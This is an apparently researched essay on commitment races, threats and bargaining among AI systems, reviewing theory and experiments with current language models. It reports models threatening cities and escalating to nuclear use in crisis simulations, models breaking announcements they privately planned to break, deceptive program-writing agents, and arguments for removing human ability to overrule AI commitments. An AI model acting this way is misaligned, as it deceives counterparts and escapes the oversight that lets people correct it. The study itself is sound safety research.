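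Commitments can also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models negotiators who can bind themselves to an offer, but whose commitments each lapse at some random time. They start by committing to incompatible offers and reach agreement once one of the commitments has lapsed, so a clash leads to a delay instead of a crash. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the agreement is. This model seems to fit many human disputes, such as strikes, in which one side's resolve eventually gives out. An instruction written into software need not weaken with time, so a model in which clashes end in a crash may fit some AI systems better.

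### Why not promise to back down?

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a race between two AI systems that want the same resource. Each can build a successor and lock it into demanding 60% of the resource. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both could lock in the demand before finding out that the other has done the same. Their successors would then demand 120% of the resource between them and be unable to compromise.

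DiGiovanni argues that the systems might reject the obvious fix, which is for each to demand 60% unless it discovers that the other has made an incompatible commitment. If your rival can see that you will back down when demands clash, it can demand 90% and wait for you to do so. In the Chicken example, a player that is sure to withdraw after a clash is no better off than one that waits, because its opponent can commit without risk and collect 5.

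If both systems promised to back down, a clash would do no damage and they could resume negotiating. But each would then gain by making its own commitment irrevocable while the other's remained revocable, and the race would start again. DiGiovanni says only that the systems might reason this way. A rival can exploit a system that it knows will always back down, but other revocable commitments may still be useful.

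People also have a reason to take humans out of the decision, since anyone who can overrule an AI system can also call off its commitments. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which increases the incentive to delegate to AI agents. Two governments might each give up some control of their AI systems, even if both wanted to keep it, for fear of being the one that backs down.

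### Demands, threats and policies

Commitments can go wrong in different ways, and a measure that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

**Incompatible demands.** In the 60% example, the two demands add up to more than the whole resource. This can happen even if neither system threatens anything unusual or misjudges how much the other wants the resource. If either system had learned of the other's commitment before making its own, it could have settled for 40%. How bad the result is depends on what happens without a deal, which might be a lawsuit or a war.

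**Badly chosen threats.** DiGiovanni gives another example, in which two agents negotiate over the values of a powerful successor. One is inclined to insist on a 50% share of those values no matter what, and the other is inclined to demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. These demands also clash, but the device turns a failed negotiation into a catastrophe. Without it, both agents would have tried to seize control, which would be bad but much better for both of them than the device going off. A threatener that commits early may choose a punishment far out of proportion to the dispute because it expects never to carry it out. It may also demand something that the target doesn't understand or can't provide. Hammond and colleagues warn that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if people can make credible threats that depend on complicated demands.

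An AI system that never intends to extort anyone might still start a war because it adopted a rule against bullies before thinking carefully about what bullying is. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

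The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both reasonable accounts of a fair deal. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. They often agree, but suppose two systems are dividing 90 computers and the first has room for only 45. The Nash solution gives them 45 each, which maximises the product. The most they could hope for is 45 and 90, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of that, or 30 and 60. If the first system has bound itself to punish anyone who leaves it fewer than 45, and the second to punish anyone who leaves it fewer than 60, each believing that it is defending itself, they would need 105 computers to avoid a fight.

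Rules for refusing threats can fail in a similar way. A shopkeeper who commits to refusing anything that sounds like a threat would be safer from extortionists, but she would also lose the wholesaler who only warned her about her unpaid bills. Kokotajlo accepted in the discussion of his post that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, but that threateners that have already committed might still harm it.

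### Is this the right description of the problem?

Kokotajlo's post responds to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today, so we shouldn't expect more of them among AI systems. He replies that an AI system could bind itself to a devastating course of action by altering its own code, which a person cannot do at will. Such commitments would also be easier to believe. Victims might find it harder to retaliate, and reputation might matter less to a system that doesn't expect to deal with many equals. He adds that humans do threaten and fight one another, especially where there is no government, and that we should want AI systems to do better.

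Another objection is that any system foolish enough to accept "commit now before the others do" would accept many other silly arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo replies only that he hopes so. A stronger reply is that the argument isn't always silly. In the Chicken example, committing is the correct choice for a player who rightly believes that *q* is below 1/6.

In the discussion, one reader objected that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't see it. If a driver wears a blindfold, throwing a steering wheel out of the window in front of him is pointless. He could add a scanner that beeps to tell him whether the other car has swerved. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, because the driver binds himself to act on what he already believes and hopes the other driver will notice the blindfold and adapt. If both drivers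 wear blindfolds and each thinks the other probably isn't wearing one, they can still crash. This seems right, since the drivers would still race to commit, but by putting on blindfolds instead of throwing out steering wheels.

Another reader argued that agents who can really bind themselves will be far more hesitant to do so than humans, since they give up so much flexibility. Kokotajlo agreed that commitments reduce flexibility and said he had already taken this into account. The loss of flexibility delays commitments, but each agent still gains by committing somewhat earlier than would be best for the group.

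A third suggestion was to make every commitment conditional on the information behind it, with an exception for anything important that turns up later. Kokotajlo answered that deciding on the exceptions still takes time, and that an agent thinking about them might realise that some bully will threaten it regardless, and "give in" by making an exception for that bully. Conditions therefore don't remove the problem, but a well-chosen one could still prevent some clashes.

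The objection that would shrink the problem most came from a commenter, who argued that an agent can push another around only as far as it can hurt it, so skill at blackmail matters little unless the two are about equally strong or destroying things is much easier than creating them. Kokotajlo granted that if one system on Earth gets far enough ahead, bargaining may not matter much on Earth. But the commenter's second exception worries people who want to prevent extreme suffering, because even a weak system may be able to cause such suffering with few resources.

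The argument also assumes that the agents are consequentialists in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, and he acknowledged in the discussion that his conclusion reverses if enough of them aren't. Suppose nobody has committed yet, and some stubborn opponents never give way to a commitment but Swerve if the other player makes none. A player who commits gets −9 against these opponents and 5 against the rest, while a player who waits gets 3 from everyone. Committing does worse than waiting once more than one opponent in seven is stubborn. Kokotajlo thinks realistic agents won't start out as consequentialists unless someone builds them that way. He fears that someone will, because the standard accounts of rationality describe such agents, or that a young system will pick up the idea from its surroundings and be caught in a race before it can change its mind.

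## Would more capable AI systems avoid these failures without help?

If advanced AI systems would work out for themselves how to avoid commitment races and executed threats, human research on these problems would change very little. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, give two conditions for such research to matter. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) First, powerful AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid damaging conflicts, either because some of them lose nothing by fighting or because they become able to start a costly conflict before they become able to avoid one. Second, conflict research must add something to alignment research. It would add nothing if aligned systems never got into conflicts that their principals would reject on reflection and we had no way to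 make misaligned systems less prone to conflict.

### The case for leaving it to the AI systems

An AI system capable of fighting a ruinous war should also be able to recognize that both sides would have preferred a deal. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only that the usual arguments for this are weak and make people overconfident.

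Greater ability would help most with the two causes of war that Fearon took most seriously, private information and the inability to commit. Clifton and colleagues describe several ways AI systems might reveal private information. Suppose military strength runs from 1 to 10, and each system can prove its true strength but can't fake a higher one. A system with strength 10 will prove it. A silent system then has at most 9, so a system with strength 9 will prove it too, and so on down to 1.

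This fails if a system can't prove its strength without revealing how its secret weapon works. In that case, each system could let the other inspect a copy of it, with the copies reporting back only what the two need for a deal. If they find that one system would win a war seven times in ten, the two can draw lots at those odds instead of fighting. To make sure the loser honours the draw, they could build a successor whose goal is to carry out the deal, an arrangement known as a value handshake.

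Clifton and colleagues also cite a theorem of Kalai and others (2010) about parties that know each other's payoffs, can make conditional commitments and can randomise together. For such parties, a deal can be an equilibrium if it gives each party more than that party could secure alone and no other deal would be better for everyone. A peaceful equilibrium is therefore always available. But the deal that most favours A and the deal that most favours B can both be equilibria, and the theorem gives the parties no reason to aim for the same one.

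All of this requires AI systems that can inspect one another and build trustworthy successors. Mature systems are more likely to be able to do this than the first ones capable of starting a war.

A simpler idea is to make greed unprofitable. Suppose two systems are dividing $10. One demands a share, and the other can only accept or reject the demand. If the other rejects it, both get nothing. A responder that considers $5 each fair can accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below five in six. The greedy system then expects a little less than $5, so it would have done better to demand $5. Similarly, the responder can accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below five in nine. Committing to a demand early doesn't help the greedy system, because the responder treats a committed opponent like any other.

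Even an early system could follow this rule, as long as others knew it did. But the rule prevents conflict only if the other side adapts to it or has the same idea of fairness. If the other system sincerely believes it deserves $6 and won't ask for less, the deal fails about one time in six, even though neither side meant to exploit the other. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect AI systems to reason about bargaining similarly enough to agree on what demand is fair.

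### Can a superintelligent system solve commitment races?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes the most direct case against Kokotajlo's worry. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. The post argues that a race puts no one under time pressure. A system has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before its own reasoning has used so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, so the system can think carefully and still meet both.

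The post also has a reply to the worry that a crude system can win by being too simple to negotiate with. Either such a system is too stupid to have any power, or something smarter created it. In the second case, the smarter creator is the real opponent, and it has to choose its ultimatum without knowing what the other side will choose.

Two careful systems might still ask for too much, so the post describes a way to limit the damage. Each side commits to a share of a pie without seeing the other's demand. If both ask for 51%, they start with 50% each. Each has bound itself to destroy whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Destroying the excess brings both down to 49%, which is two points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share. This widens the shortfall and triggers more destruction,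 until each has 47%.

Without the extra punishment, a side could ask for 70% at no risk, since it would get 70% from a pushover and still get 49% from a firm opponent.

How well this works depends on how far apart the demands are. If both sides demand *d*% under the same rules, and each tries to leave the other exactly the share it didn't demand for itself, each gets 200 − 3*d* percent. Demands of 60% leave them with 20% each, and demands of two-thirds leave nothing. Both sides therefore lose little if they misjudge each other slightly, but the losses grow with the size of the error. The post relies on superintelligent systems guessing each other's demands well.

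The author later became less sure, and in a note of 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because each side has to settle its commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be swayed by it. Three days later, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. A system could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any opponent that locked in an ultimatum before realising that the exception would exist. The exception seems harmless, since an opponent that didn't know about it can't have been encouraged by it. But if systems add such exceptions, locking in an ultimatum out of ignorance becomes advantageous, and the race may return. The author now claims only that the scheme could keep a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

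The argument is mainly about superintelligent systems on opposite sides of the universe that know each other only through simulation. Neither can attack the other, so waiting is safe. Two rival AI projects on Earth can't assume that waiting is safe, so even if the argument is sound, we could infer little from it about the first capable systems.

### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory can recommend a choice that looks bad at the time. Suppose a stranger who can reliably predict your choices tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs you $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

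The same reasoning can protect an agent from extortion. Suppose an extortionist threatens to do $1,000 of damage to a shop unless the shopkeeper pays him $200. Once he has made the threat, paying is cheaper. But a policy of refusing keeps away extortionists who can predict her, so an updateless shopkeeper refuses even if she never bound herself in advance. If she can always act as an earlier self would have wanted, she seems not to need to race anyone to a commitment.

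Whether refusing is the best policy depends on what kinds of extortionists there are. Suppose a fraction *r* of them threaten everyone, regardless of whether they predict the target will pay, and the rest threaten only people who will pay. A shopkeeper who pays loses $200 to every extortionist. If she refuses, she loses $1,000 to each extortionist who threatens everyone and nothing to the others, so refusing is better only if *r* is below 20%. Two shopkeepers can therefore both reason correctly and still choose differently, because one whose prior beliefs (the ones she has before learning anything about her situation) put *r* at 10% will refuse, and one whose prior beliefs put it at 30% will pay.

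The dispute over whether updatelessness ends races is largely about this question. In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop a closely related theory, objects to the idea that an updateless agent would fear information. He argues that such an agent can learn anything it likes, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Knowing something could leave it worse off only if another agent deliberately punished it for knowing.

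Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but points out that they must still decide how much to let what they learn about a rival affect their actions. Adapting to a rival avoids some conflicts but, as in any commitment race, encourages the rival to make greedy demands. No rule resolves this trade-off for every set of prior beliefs, so agents who start with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies.

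Soto's argument seems stronger, since two agents could fit everything Yudkowsky says about information and still crash. In the game of Chicken, two updateless players who decide not to be swayed by each other's commitments must again guess how likely the other is to Dare. DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness could prevent commitments that overlook obvious contingencies, but argues that agents would still have reasons to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. The agents then race when they choose their policies, and which of them crash depends on their prior beliefs.

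One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but always takes account of its own calculations. Thinking longer would then never put it at a disadvantage by its own standards. Soto replied that other agents might not give up the advantages of ignoring some calculations, especially if they made commitments early. He also thought almost all deliberation is probably mostly safe in practice, because of the values and rules of thumb that agents happen to have.

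The optimistic argument also assumes that capable systems will adopt a theory of this kind, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the related theory that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, and tries to explain why it has had trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy. DiGiovanni argues that even if a theory does well by its own standard, this doesn't show that agents who follow it will gain more resources than others, as they would need to for competition to favour them. A more conventional agent might get many of the same benefits by committing in advance. Even if competition eventually favoured updateless agents, it might not do so before the first dangerous negotiations.

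### Why skill at other tasks may not be enough

Soto disputes the common expectation that superintelligent systems will bargain well because they will do everything else well. Some tasks get harder as the players improve. A smarter system will find it easier to beat a human at the board game Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter negotiators may find more reliable ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more than their share. We would need a further argument to conclude that coordination will improve faster than these tactics.

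DiGiovanni adds that solving one kind of cooperation problem doesn't solve every kind. If two firms would both profit from a shared safety standard but each would like to cheat on it, a binding contract is enough, because they agree on what they want. It isn't enough in bargaining, where the parties disagree about which contract to sign.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges gives the example of two friends who would rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They can't work out where to meet through intelligence alone. They could adopt a principle, such as choosing whatever gives them the most enjoyment in total, or whatever shares it most equally. But if one principle favours Stravinsky and the other favours Bach, they have to bargain over principles, and any method for choosing among principles will favour someone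 too. Torges allows that most advanced systems might be reasonable enough to argue their way to an acceptable principle, but sees no guarantee that training will select for such reasoning.

Two perfectly rational systems can also have incompatible expectations, as when two Chicken players each have decent evidence that the other will Swerve. Torges thinks this is especially likely for separately developed AI systems, since their expectations could depend on the random numbers they started with or the opponents they trained against. Some evidence from humans suggests that background matters. In a take-it-or-leave-it bargaining experiment, Western university students usually offered 42–48% on average, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one, though Torges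 notes that distrust of strangers might explain this. AI systems trained on much the same text could be more alike than these groups of people.

A system that could read its rival's program and adjust its own demand might choose not to, because it foresees that the rival could have included an instruction to demand more from anyone who looks. The rival might do this because whoever looks is probably prepared to give way. This problem could affect very advanced systems as much as early ones, but it depends on both sides thinking that the better deal is worth the risk of a fight. If fights are bad enough and neither side is very confident that the other will yield, at least one of them should prefer to look.

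More capability also doesn't change a system's goals. Clifton and colleagues think an AI system would probably lose something from conflict, but even mild spite reduces the number of deals it prefers to fighting. Training could produce such spite by accident. If developers keep whichever agent beats its rivals by the widest margin, an agent benefits from giving up one point to make its rivals lose three.

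### Early decisions that bind later systems

Even if very advanced systems would avoid these failures, the first systems able to start a destructive conflict might not. Clifton and colleagues point out that these early systems may be unable to design trustworthy successors, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee the conflicts their own reasoning will lead to. Or they may have these abilities but not enough time to use them, because a project that stops to make its system more transparent could fall dangerously far behind.

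If threats become only somewhat more credible, more people may find them worth making, and total losses could rise even if perfect credibility would have prevented conflict. The third obstacle that Clifton and colleagues describe applies to a much later period, when civilisations run by AI may be so complex that only a resource-intensive simulation could reveal how willing they are to fight.

The early period matters so much because decisions made then can remain binding later. Two successors that are each locked into demanding 60% of the same resource will still clash, even if their designers understand bargaining perfectly a year later. Early choices could also rule out safe Pareto improvements. This argument assumes that binding decisions will come before the wisdom to make them well. It is much weaker if AI systems learn to bargain before anyone trusts them with weapons or irrevocable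 commitments.

An aligned system should consult its overseers before doing anything irreversible, which would prevent many mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives reasons this might fail. The system may have unintentionally corrupted its overseers' judgement, or some catastrophe may have left them unable to step in. The overseers may also have approved a bad commitment.

Aligned AI assistants might research conflict much faster than people can, so the Center accepts that we should leave them the questions that can wait. It prioritizes working out how to use such assistants without locking in bad commitments. This work could produce a manual telling overseers which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to forbid at first, perhaps including any reasoning about distant superintelligences. The manual could leave bargaining unsolved as long as it got the first aligned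 systems to a point from which they could reason well later.

If alignment fails, instructions of this kind won't help much, but developers may still be able to influence how prone a system is to conflict. Even if they don't know which goal it will end up with, they could stop rewarding it for harming rivals, which removes one source of spite whatever its goal. They would have to do this before the system starts behaving well only to get through training.

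### Could developers coordinate instead?

Torges argues that developers are better placed to prevent these clashes than the more capable systems that come after them, partly because developers know less. Suppose two developers can make their systems compatible in two ways. One would eventually give developer A 60 units and developer B 40, the other would do the reverse, and a conflict would leave each with 10. If neither developer can tell which arrangement favours whom, each expects 50 from either one and will accept both. Successors that can work out who gets the 60 face the same problem as the friends choosing a concert. Torges adds that most people care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting the last bit of a gain, which should also make agreement easier.

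The developers could build one joint system or separate systems that are compatible. Since nobody can write a fairness standard directly into a neural network, making separate systems compatible would probably mean agreeing on rewards and training environments. Systems might also become compatible without any agreement, if companies notice that early systems interact badly and adjust them, or if they all adopt the same bargaining software from a third party.

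Developers may fail to coordinate even if both understand the problem. In Torges's simple model, a developer who sees what the other has chosen does best to choose a compatible design. If they choose at the same time, they may choose incompatible designs. If they release a series of systems, each has a reason to hold out in the early rounds for the arrangement it prefers. Coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and then there may never be a second system powerful enough to fight the first.

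## How do present AI systems behave when they bargain or face threats?

Researchers can't yet test how highly advanced AI systems would bargain, but they can test today's language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, like the ones behind ChatGPT). In some experiments the models conceded too much, and in others they refused to concede anything. Their behavior seems to depend heavily on the game's rewards and the instructions they receive.

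### A trading game with people and AI systems

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, gave people and AI systems the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50, but each player privately values chips of other colours at between $0.10 and $1.00. A player who values a blue chip at $0.20 can swap it for a green chip with someone who values the blue chip at $0.90, and both gain. Each player proposes three trades, which the other two can accept or reject.

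The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games in groups of three and each received real money for their gains in one of their games. The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that used each accepted or rejected offer to estimate how much the other players valued their chips.

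With three colours of chips, GPT-4o achieved 62% of the largest possible total gain and people achieved 59%. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian agents did best, with 74–80%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst, with 42–45%.

GPT-4o matched the human total but bargained quite differently. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models tended to offer more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other models usually accepted these offers. GPT-4o traded so readily that it often used up chips it could have exchanged for more later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and gained the most, even though the others often refused.

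An agent that concedes this easily invites greedy demands. Qian and colleagues suggest that people might bargain harder once they realise they are facing such a model, but the experiment couldn't test this because every group contained only one kind of player. Players also had no way to make threats, since they couldn't talk and rejecting a trade left everyone's position unchanged. Accepted trades were final, but players couldn't commit to future offers. The models' basic instructions were a simple adaptation of the ones for people, and more elaborate instructions made little difference. Both models date from May 2024, so newer ones may bargain differently.

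### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In some early crisis simulations, models escalated for absurd reasons. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to act as an assistant launched a full nuclear attack. It gave the reason "I just want to have peace in the world."

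Newer models reason much more coherently about a crisis, but they still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in a two-player simulation called Project Kahn. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, both models announced their intentions, then simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcements were not binding.

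The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that." The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often didn't follow through. Claude made only 34 and followed through more reliably, but opponents de-escalated about as often after its threats (29%) as after GPT-5.2's (27%). To know whether the threats had any effect, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

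Some of the threats were meant to deter, such as a warning that any nuclear launch would bring retaliation, while others demanded a concession. In a contest over mineral deposits, Gemini threatened to launch its nuclear weapons at the other country's cities unless that country immediately stopped all its operations. This is a threat against bystanders, chosen because the target would badly want to prevent it. The model didn't have to come up with the idea itself, because one of the 30 options was to target major cities and demand surrender. Claude went as far as that option in 64% of its games, though it never chose all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation randomly made its chosen action more extreme, to imitate accidents.

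Eight of the options in Payne's simulation were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. The simulation rewarded different behaviour from the game in which GPT-4o gave away its chips, so the contrast doesn't show that models have become more stubborn. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalated further gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. Threats against cities earned their full value in territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable.

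The instructions also encouraged escalation. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. In one scenario, allies would defect if the leader backed down. In another, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated. A person who took these instructions literally might have escalated too.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne attributes the change mainly to the deadlines but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Either way, a developer who had tested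 GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

Payne also found that credible threats did not reliably prevent escalation. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, but they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. These are single games in different scenarios, so they don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the effect of credibility depends on what an agent is committed to doing. GPT-5.2's restraint was often credible, and other models took advantage of it.

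All these threats came from one AI system and were aimed at another. By contrast, the 2026 test prompts in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* include threats by an airline against an airport, some of them pointless. The models in the tournament also had only fictional countries to lose, and they may have recognised that the crisis was a test. This could have made them more reckless than they would be in a real crisis, or more careful if their training had rewarded looking safe. So we can't use the tournament to estimate how often AI systems would threaten cities if they controlled real weapons.

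### Do models do what they announce?

In Project Kahn, Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced 72% and 75% of the time, while Gemini did so only half the time. Claude became less consistent as the stakes rose. Its minor actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions around the threshold of nuclear use were more aggressive than it had announced.

A model that breaks its announcement may have lied or changed its mind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having each model write down a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. They tested three leading models in six games of ten rounds each. Models that broke an announcement had usually planned to in private, and in the games with the most deception this was true of more than 90% of broken announcements. But the same model could be completely honest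 in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so a single game is not enough to label a model honest or dishonest.

Some models treated the announcements as binding, though they weren't. Others treated them as cheap talk, game theorists' term for statements that commit nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. When Shi and colleagues had different models play together, the difference led to unequal payoffs from the first round, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. This is a small example of the clash of expectations that Torges predicts between separately developed AI systems.

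### Binding contracts

Models cooperate much more when they can make agreements that the rules enforce. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its version of the best-known such game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

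A contract can remove the temptation to defect. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. A player who defects alone then gets 1 point instead of 3. If both defect, the transfers cancel out and each still gets 1. Cooperating gives a player 2 points whatever the other does, so both have a selfish reason to cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with three other arrangements. In one, the models played repeatedly against the same partner. In another, they changed partners but could see each new partner's record. In the third, they could let a mediator choose for them, and they knew in advance how its choice would depend on the number of players using it. The table gives the results from more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0% is what the models would get if everyone defected, and 100% if everyone cooperated. The last column shows what happened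 in a simulation where higher-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, detailed records | 23% | Not calculated |
| Changing partners, simpler records | 32% | Not calculated |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The instructions told each model to maximise its own points, so the low score without any arrangement doesn't show that the models would be equally selfish without that instruction. The high scores with contracts are encouraging for situations where everyone can gain, but they are weaker evidence about commitment races. Each model proposed a contract and the group voted to choose one, so no model could lock in a demand before the others had a say. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which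 letting each player commit to payments on its own was not enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The models also shared the gains unequally. With contracts available, the version of Gemini that didn't reason before answering averaged 114%, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 56%, and the researchers describe it as sometimes overly nice. These games had an obvious cooperative outcome to aim for, whereas in a game like Chicken the models would also have to settle who gets the better deal.

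*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares contracts that a program enforces with agreements in ordinary language. With the ordinary-language agreements, another language model rereads the whole negotiation every turn and decides whether a move is covered. This is closer to how people make deals, since real contracts are rarely as precise as a rule about points, but an agent can bind itself to an agreement without knowing exactly how that model will interpret it.

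A commitment race would be easiest to see in an experiment where several parties make binding commitments one after another, each limiting what they can do later. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) identifies the lack of such experiments as a gap in existing tests of negotiation.

### Programs that opponents can read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used a setup closer to the program games that theorists study. They first tested whether language models could understand a strategy from its code. The models read 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the informative names in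 the code with meaningless ones.

If models read commitments about this well, errors would be common but might not be enough to discourage anyone from committing. In the earlier game of Chicken, suppose Player 1 commits to Dare and Player 2 misreads the commitment 12% of the time and Dares as well. Player 1 gets 5 when Player 2 reads it correctly and −9 when they crash, which averages about 3.3. That is still slightly better than the 3 it would get if both Swerved. So Player 1 might commit even though nearly one game in eight would end in a crash. (The numbers are only an illustration, since predicting cooperation is a different task from recognising a threat.)

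Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code before acting. Between rounds, each copy could see its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their points, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. They ran ten matches for each pairing, each with ten rounds of programming.

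The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. When successful agents became more common, the outcome depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over and remain stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, where taking the other player's coins costs that player two points, the agents that only maximised their points took over.

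The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first round of programming, and later relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. An agent facing a single irreversible threat would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

The commitments in this experiment were weaker than the ones that worry Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni. A program was binding while it played, but the language model that wrote it could replace it in the next round. No model could build a successor and lock it into a demand for years. The opponent could read the program, but not the much more complex model that wrote it.

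### Testing for hasty commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test more directly whether models would rush into bad commitments. In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni proposes looking for cases where a model recommends an irreversible commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when the user has asked for one. Other tests would check whether a model with enough time and the right tools looks for better options before a high-stakes decision, and whether it is overconfident about questions on which experts disagree.

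The tests would start as conversations with a single model. In later tests, language models would negotiate with each other through subordinate agents, and then play in more realistic settings. These include Project Kahn and *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a version of the board game Diplomacy in which countries can also gain by investing in their own people's welfare. The Center also wants to test whether simple measures such as giving a model information about safe Pareto improvements before it answers would help.

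The agenda links to a preliminary example, and DiGiovanni reports from informal experience that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. This is much weaker evidence than a systematic test would provide. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones. Training a model to avoid these failures could also change its bargaining in other, harmful ways, which is one reason the Center is looking for specific mistakes instead of trying to change how models bargain in general.

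## Can an extra goal draw threats away from what matters?

An agent defends a surrogate goal as strongly as its original goals, even though its principal loses nothing if someone thwarts the surrogate goal. Surrogate goals are meant to make an executed threat harmless. They don't stop extortion, because the agent may still give in to threats.

According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first account of them in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere. If she refuses and he follows through, he makes a useless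 ball of platinum instead of killing her. People can't easily change what they care about, but designers might be able to build such a goal into an AI system.

### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

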